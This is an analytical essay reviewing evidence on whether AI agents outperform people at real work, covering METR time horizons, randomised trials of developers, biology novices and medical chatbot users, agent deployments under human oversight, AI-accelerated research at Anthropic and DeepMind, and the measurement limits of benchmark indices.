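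METR has also tried models on a task from its own field. In one open-ended task from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at rating the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. But the summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

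These two statements are hard to reconcile. METR's bar may be lower than what its staff would call useful, or the best designs may be so close to the line that the verdict depends on how the question is asked. Newsroom America does not explain which. The evidence supports the claim that the best designs are close to useful and have improved a lot in a year, but not that METR could hand the job over.

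The result on philosophical arguments is harder to interpret because there is no answer key. If METR used people's ratings as the standard, a model would lose marks whenever its judgement differed from theirs, even if it had found a flaw they missed. The evaluation designs are better evidence about work because the people who judged them design evaluations themselves and would know whether they could use one.

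Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the Princeton reliability research, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

### Why judgement might lag behind

A common explanation for these results is that AI companies train models largely on work that a program can check. Nobody can train a model this way to choose research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and experts may disagree even then.

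METR's results fit this explanation. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this judgement mainly on the model's strong performance in speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

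The recent speed-up in AI progress fits too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve without external tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on working without such tools. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

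Money may also explain the same pattern. According to Epoch AI, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Software engineers' total pay is therefore about nine times that of writers, so AI companies would have a strong reason to improve coding first even if writing were just as easy to check. If money is the main cause, judgement could improve quickly once companies invest in it.

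Agents may do poorly even on work that is easy to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent research paper they have never seen. It is fairly easy to measure how much a new technique improves a model, yet the agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the gains from the human technique, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test so far covers a single technique, but it suggests that agents have trouble finding new ideas even when they can measure whether an idea works. The high cost of each experiment may contribute by limiting how many ideas an agent can try.

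### Whether the gap is closing

In February, Epoch AI cited a finding that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both trends continued, agents would reach any given horizon in computer use about three years after reaching it in software.

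It is unclear whether judgement is improving in a similar way. The year's progress on METR's evaluation designs is the strongest evidence that it is. In Epoch's results, Claude Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next while Astra gained nothing, assuming the tasks and marking stayed the same between October and November. Both comparisons are too short to establish a trend, and the last few criteria on a rubric may be the hardest to meet.

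Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish. People have to judge each result, and their standards may change as they get used to better work. To separate progress from changes in marking, an organisation could keep a fixed set of tasks, including those that models already pass. It could also mix older models' work with the new results without telling the judges which is which.

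Ho's three tasks are a smaller test of the theory that AI learns easily checked work first. He gave even odds that an AI would rebuild the website by late 2027, move an article to the newsletter and website by mid-2028, and write an article he liked by late 2028 or early 2029. Ho finds writing the article much easier than building the website, but he expects AI to take longer to learn it, partly because good writing is hard to measure. If agents can write an article he likes before they can do the other two tasks, how easily work can be checked probably matters less than he thinks.

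## Experiments and records from actual use

Epoch AI's staff judged what models could produce with little or no help. In most workplaces, however, a person writes the instructions, checks the agent's work and decides what to keep, so the result depends on both of them. Researchers can measure this joint result with a randomised trial. They randomly choose which people or tasks get AI, then compare how long the work takes or how well it turns out. Apart from the AI, the two groups should differ only by chance.

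### Developers with and without AI

The best-known trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, so its result is now out of date. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

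Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting average reductions of 39% and 38%.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output, which may explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Someone who knows a million lines of code well has less to gain from a tool that lacks that knowledge, so the slowdown partly reflects the developers' expertise. The same tools might have saved time on a small new project.

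### Developers who would not give up AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

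METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

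Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to one hour each, so it saves 18 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds those two tasks from a trial, the trial will show that AI saves no time.

The second trial had other faults. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then couldn't say how long either had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI.

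METR repeated its study, but the result is very weak evidence of how much time AI saves. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates this problem by reporting that METR could not repeat the study. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. This seems likely, since the estimates moved in that direction and the known biases mostly make the savings look smaller.

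A better design is hard to find. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but the trial would be less realistic than the first, in which they worked on problems from their own projects. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would probably lead even more of the keenest AI users to decline to take part.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that score highly on biology benchmarks also help people do laboratory work. The team, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind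 and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance.

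The trial had only nine completions, too few to detect a moderate benefit. Its confidence interval for the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of AI users than internet users completed the step. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a modest one.

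Some of the shortfall came from the models, which often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. But much laboratory work depends on manual skill, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. If AI performance is defined to exclude physical work, the wrong sequences would count against a model but clumsy pipetting would not.

### Patients who asked a chatbot

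A trial led from the University of Oxford separated the models' knowledge from their users' results more clearly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the problem might be and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The team also tested the models on the same situations without users.

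| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always use the model's correct suggestions.

The failures in the two rows have different causes. Nearly all the failures to name a condition arose in the conversation, because the models could name one almost every time when they had the full description. On the choice of care, the decision that matters most, the models were wrong more than 40% of the time even with the full description, and accuracy was at least another 12 percentage points lower when people used them.

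All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The gap between the two columns is harder to dismiss, because a test that supplies every symptom still can't measure whether a model would have asked about a missing one. Doctors have to ask about symptoms that patients leave out, so failing to ask is a fault in a model meant to do a doctor's job, even if the patient could have explained things better.

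### From a good score to a good result

An agent with a high benchmark score can still disappoint an organisation for four reasons: the agent may be unreliable, people may give it poor instructions or ignore its good answers, checking its work may take too long, or staff may rarely use it. Only the first is a property of the agent, but all four reduce the time savings that a trial or company measures.

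Suppose every task in an office takes an hour by hand. An AI agent gets 80% of them right when its instructions are complete, but employees' instructions are incomplete, so in practice it gets 60% right. Checking each result takes 20 minutes, and an employee redoes the failures by hand. Employees use the agent on half their tasks. Those tasks take an average of 44 minutes of an employee's time instead of 60, which saves 16 minutes per task, or 8 minutes averaged over all tasks.

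| What changes | Working time saved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The agent is always right when its instructions are complete | 21% |
| Employees' instructions are complete | 23% |
| Checking takes 5 minutes | 26% |
| Employees use the agent on every task | 27% |
| All four | 92% |

The saving is twice as large in the row where employees use the agent on every task as in the first row, although the agent is equally good in both. The office could easily mistake a 13% saving for evidence that the agent is weak. In this example, making the agent perfect would help less than any of the other changes.

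In practice, the causes are harder to separate because they affect one another. A less reliable agent needs more checking, and people are slower to adopt a tool they have to check. The 2025 developer trial probably involved both. METR can measure the total effect on time without knowing how much each cause contributed.

### What companies let agents do

Companies that deploy agents usually keep them under close control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in regular use or pilot trials. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About three-quarters relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge.

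The interviewed teams often introduced agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is there to catch them. Even agents that served outside customers typically assisted an expert, who checked the final output. The agents were still useful with this oversight. Some took minutes to respond, but their developers said they were still ten times as fast as people. One team's agent, for example, prepares requests for insurance approval so that clinicians don't have to.

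A ten-step limit reflects how much risk a company is willing to take, and the agent may be able to do much more. The limit may also be the easiest way to get dependable results from an agent that works well for ten steps and badly for fifty. Pan and colleagues studied agents that companies had kept, many of them found through the researchers' own professional contacts, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many deployments fail. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and the typical limit may have risen since.

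A newer record comes from Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The 88% could cover very different amounts of human work, because a programmer who adds one sentence of guidance and one who writes half the code both count as contributing. If most changes needed only a sentence of guidance, the agents would be doing nearly all the work, though they still couldn't do it unattended. An employer deciding whether to replace programmers would want to know how many hours people spent on each change and how often the company later had to undo changes that no one had steered.

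### Whole programs rewritten by agents

Some 2026 projects gave agents far more freedom than the ten-step limit allows. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes converting Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of the work, with a team supporting him. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. If that team had five engineers, each earning the US median salary of $133,000, their pay would have been between $665,000 and $1.33 million. The AI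 bill excludes the pay of the people who took part, but the saving still looks large.

No team of people did the same rewrite for comparison, so the estimate of a year or two is an informed guess. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in AI coding tools, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. A company whose rewrite failed would also be less likely to write about it. Even so, very few engineers could produce a working program of this size so quickly by hand. These projects are strong evidence that one person with agents can now do some work that used to take a team.

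Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting software because the old program already defines what the new one has to do. Nobody has to decide what customers want, and an agent can run both versions and compare the results. Most of DeepMind's code changes presumably had no existing program to copy. That may be why agents can convert half a million lines in 11 days at one company while people still direct most changes at DeepMind.

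### Hours that people say they save

Surveys reach far more people than trials, but they rely on people's impressions. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues report a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used it every day.

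The scientists estimated that they saved seven hours, or 17.5% of a 40-hour week. That is close to the 20% that METR's developers believed they had saved, although they had actually lost time. The scientists may well be right, since they used newer models and do different work. But their estimate alone can't establish it, because people don't see how long the same work would have taken without AI.

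The survey's more informative finding is that about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. If half of a scientist's work becomes ten times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. It can't become more than twice as fast, however much AI speeds up the first half.

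Programming has the same limit. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Kwa, a METR researcher, describes a team that can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Counting such a team's lines of code would show a huge gain even though its products had hardly improved.

How much AI people use is an even worse measure. The Next Web reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked employees by their AI use, measured in tokens (units of text), and that Uber spent its AI budget in four months. Both companies found that more use didn't mean more output. Amazon's employees had gamed the leaderboard, according to VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*.

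That article also reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers estimated in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. A gain in value can differ a lot from a gain in speed. Someone who uses AI to build a tool that would otherwise never have existed has gained something, but the tool may be worth much less than the weeks of work it would have taken to build by hand.

METR itself is suspicious of such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people estimate this kind of effect poorly.

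### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an eleven-week study, from August to October 2026, in which a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

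The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

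Outsiders can't repeat the calculation with public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. He adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is some reassurance that it wasn't just confirming its existing beliefs.

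It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

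METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's statement about itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

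A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate that effect with a three-step argument. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Let c and s be the contributions of compute and better methods to the earlier rate of progress. To make the total k times as fast, researchers must find better methods faster by a factor of

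k + (k − 1) × c/s

For k = 2, the factor is 3 if the two contributed equally and 2.5 if better methods contributed twice as much. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so output grows with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, and researchers have been using up the easy ones faster than before. Allowing for this, she estimates roughly 10 times, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

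A small change in the starting figure changes this estimate a lot. With METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same formula gives 1.6 to 1.8 for better methods. Squaring that gives only about 3 for labour, before allowing for harder problems. The staff's estimate of 12 adds little support, because it is the kind of self-report that METR had criticised in May.

A tenfold gain would also require AI to save nearly all of the time that researchers' work used to take. If 10% of the work still took as long as before, the gain couldn't exceed tenfold even if the rest took no time. Such a gain is compatible with METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. AI could be doing more than 90% of the work that used to take up researchers' time while people still made the decisions the result depends on. The company would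 be working much faster without having an agent that outperforms its researchers at their whole job.

Google DeepMind reported in the same month that its progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's code. In late November, however, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two companies use different indices, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic gets more out of AI or only measures its progress differently.

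### National productivity

If agents were saving large amounts of work across the economy, output per hour should eventually rise. In the United States, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

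Even a big gain in a few occupations would hardly show in these figures. Suppose AI saves seven hours of a 40-hour week for 5% of all workers, and they use all the saved time to produce more. They then produce 21% more per hour. If their work is worth about as much as everyone else's, national output per hour rises by about 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

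Much of the gain may also come late or go unmeasured. A company may need years to reorganise its work around agents, and people may use the hours they save to check output or work less hard. If an agent helps a lawyer write a better contract for the same fee, the improvement may not appear in the statistics.

A rise in output wouldn't be clear evidence that agents are useful either, because building data centres raises output whether or not the agents running in them work. Furman estimates that this construction has raised US output by about 0.3%.

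## From many test results to a verdict on most tasks

Every result so far covers a small part of paid work, so a claim about "most tasks" is an inference from the tasks people have tested to the far larger number they haven't. A test result applies only to the sampling frame, which is the full list of tasks from which the testers drew their sample.

### Choosing a list

For work in the United States, the obvious list of tasks is O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes about 19,000 tasks across roughly 900 occupations, with ratings of how important each task is and how often workers do it. Testers interested in desk work would first have to remove the physical tasks.

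An O\*NET entry briefly describes a task, such as analysing financial statements, without specifying a client, files or deadline. Testers still have to find real statements to analyse, and an agent might handle a small shop's accounts well but a bank's badly. Testers therefore need to draw the examples at random too, perhaps from the past year's work at many different firms. Picking them by hand would lose much of the benefit of drawing the entries at random.

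### Counting tasks, hours or wages

Suppose a list has 100 tasks in three groups, and an agent is better than people at every task in one group and worse at every task in the other two.

| Kind of work | Tasks on the list | Share of hours | Pay per hour | Is the agent better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and programming | 55 | 30% | $80 | Yes |
| Customer service | 30 | 50% | $20 | No |
| Management and negotiation | 15 | 20% | $60 | No |

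The agent is better than people at 55% of the tasks, which take up 30% of the hours and account for 52% of the wages. It therefore outperforms people at most of the work when measured by number of tasks or by wages, but not by hours.

Counting tasks is the least dependable method because the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If its editors split each customer service task in two, the agent would be better at only 55 of 130 tasks, or 42%, even though neither the agent nor the work had changed. Weighting tasks by hours avoids this problem because splitting a task doesn't change its total hours. But O\*NET records how often workers do a task, not how long it takes, so testers would have to estimate the hours.

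Weighting tasks by wages comes closest to measuring the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. But if agents make analysis cheaper, analysts' pay may fall, which would reduce the share of wages paid for tasks where agents outperform humans. Testers can avoid this by fixing the weights at their values in a particular year.

Evaluators can also apply the weights when they sample tasks. If a task's chance of selection is proportional to the hours people spend on it, the unweighted share of sampled tasks that the agent wins estimates the share of hours people spend on tasks it would win. GDPval's published results instead use five tasks from each occupation, so the overall win rate counts every occupation equally, however many people work in it.

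Some testers reject broad lists. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models earn back their cost, so a benchmark based on O\*NET or shares of national output is aimed at the wrong sectors. Their own benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. It has 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

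This is a sensible choice for an investor who wants to know which model is ahead in lucrative fields, but it can't support a claim about most tasks in either direction. Because Kan and colleagues were looking for tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, the best model's score of 12% at the benchmark's release is very weak evidence of how much ordinary work it can do.

### What 200 random tasks can establish

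Suppose testers draw 200 tasks at random from a list and an agent does better than people on 120 of them. The observed share is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, about 53% to 67%, is entirely above half, so the result supports the claim that the agent is better than people at most tasks on that list.

With 110 wins, the interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so the agent may be better at most of the tasks, but the test hasn't established it. The agent needs about 115 wins for the whole interval to be above 50%. If "most" means at least 90%, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, it needs about 189 wins.

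These figures assume that the 200 tasks are independent, but tasks from the same occupation usually aren't. An agent that can't read architectural drawings will fail several of an architect's tasks for that reason. Suppose the testers draw five tasks from each of 40 occupations, and results within an occupation have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 tasks then provide about as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 91, independent ones. The interval for 120 wins widens to about 50% to 70%, and the claim is no longer secure. Drawing one task from each of 200 occupations would avoid this problem but take more work to organise.

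Tasks that the testers can't use may matter even more. Some involve confidential files, and others depend on a long relationship with a client. Suppose the testers draw 300 tasks but can use only 200, and the agent wins 120 of those. Its true share of all 300 could be anywhere from 40%, if it would have lost the other 100, to 73%, if it would have won them all. That range is more than twice as wide as the confidence interval, and testing more usable tasks wouldn't narrow it. The unused tasks are probably harder for agents, since they tend to require private knowledge or other people.

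### One scale for many benchmarks

No one has run such a test. What exists is a large collection of benchmarks that different people built for different purposes, and the best-known attempt to combine them is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

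score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark should score 88% and a model one unit below it 27%, so models with those scores are three units apart. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that best fit all the results at once. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

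The units of the scores are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. A new result can shift every score slightly, even for models that nobody has retested.

Jaeho Lee's breakdown for Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's October score for Astra was 169. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in November. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

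Small gaps on the index may not be real. The 90% interval for o3, a model from April 2025, runs from 145.3 to 148.5. If the newer models' intervals are about as wide, the two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Astra had the higher general score and scored 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 164 on the software ones, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who chose a programming agent by general score would have picked the weaker one. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in most generations of Claude, which were relatively strong at software and weak at mathematics, although the gap in mathematics had nearly closed by Opus 4.6.

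According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 160. Epoch adjusts the mathematics and software scales to match the overall scale, so the scores don't show whether AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at software, or which is improving faster.

Difficulty on this scale means difficulty for AI models, which is the more serious limit when comparing AI with people. The index includes no human professionals. Epoch could give people the same benchmarks and calculate a score for them, but the score would be hard to interpret. A single scale works for models because a model that is good at one benchmark tends to be good at the others. People's abilities also tend to be correlated, but in a different pattern, so one number would describe their results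 on AI benchmarks much less well.

### An order without distances

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the index and other measures can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. If one pupil gets six answers out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that the first is 50% better. A thermometer is different, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

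Epoch describes the index's scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. These equal steps depend on the formula's assumption that scores on every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions, follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, though the curve can be shifted or stretched for each benchmark. Lewis sees no reason why they should, and without that assumption the data provide only a ranking.

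The data don't show which curve is right either. When the index's developers tried a straight line cut off at both ends, it fitted the results about as well as the S-shaped curve. Lewis accepts that this choice has little effect on the broad picture. He considers it a more serious problem that benchmarks change along with the models. Many new reasoning tests were published from 2024 onwards, just as companies began to release reasoning models. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The faster progress since 2024 might therefore come partly from the change in tests, though he calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

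METR's time horizons have a natural unit, the hour, but treating hours as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so an exponential rise in horizons could reflect a steady rise in ability.

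One reader of the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replied that the index and time horizons express the same thing in different units. Epoch's figures fit this. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double about every 130 days, close to METR's January estimate of 131. But Lewis had already said that the two charts are essentially the same picture, and their agreement doesn't show which one, if either, measures capability in equal steps.

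The best reply is that temperature scales are conventions too. Another reader points out that a degree near absolute zero is far harder to remove than a degree at room temperature, and that different kinds of thermometer disagree between the points where their makers calibrate them to match. Scientists judge a measure by whether it predicts the outcomes they need. By this standard, a 10-point gain doesn't have to mean the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, as long as index scores predict something useful, such as how much work employers will accept.

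The reply asks for the right thing, but the index has a mixed record. It tracks time horizons on software tasks well, but it did not predict the 17-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work, since the two models have nearly the same index score. Early thermometer makers could also check their instruments against fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, but Lewis notes that AI has very few.

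His argument weakens claims about speed much more than claims about most tasks. A forecast that AI will pass some level in 2028 because its score has risen steadily relies on the distances between scores. To find out whether an agent outperforms people at most tasks, testers only need to know whose work is better on each task, which is a question of order. The share of tasks the agent wins is then an ordinary proportion. Lewis himself recommends replacing general questions about capability with specific ones.

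### Averages, minimums and uneven profiles

A verdict also has to account for AI systems being better at some tasks than others. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shows how much the verdict depends on the way scores are combined. It divides intelligence into ten areas, following a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, and gives a system up to 10 points in each. The total is the system's AGI score, out of 100%.

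| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its scores are too old to describe current models, but they still show how the verdict depends on the way results are combined. Its total score was a little more than halfway to the level of a well-educated adult. It scored zero in its weakest area because it couldn't form lasting memories. It earned at least half the points in five areas and full points in two.

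Averaging test results lets high scores hide failures. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn would be a kind of amnesia. Using the lowest score has the opposite problem, because a single weakness decides the verdict even if it hardly affects the system's work. Long-term memory, for example, matters little to a translator who gets a complete document each time.

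Counting finished tasks accounts for an agent's weaknesses better than its average or minimum score does. Suppose one agent can't store memories and another can't tell musical notes apart, but both are excellent at everything else. Their average and minimum scores are the same. If 60% of the tasks on a list need lasting memory and 2% need a musical ear, the first agent can complete at most 40% of the tasks and the second up to 98%. The count therefore weights each weakness by how many tasks it affects. An agent that works around a weakness, for instance by keeping good notes, also gets credit for the tasks it completes that way.

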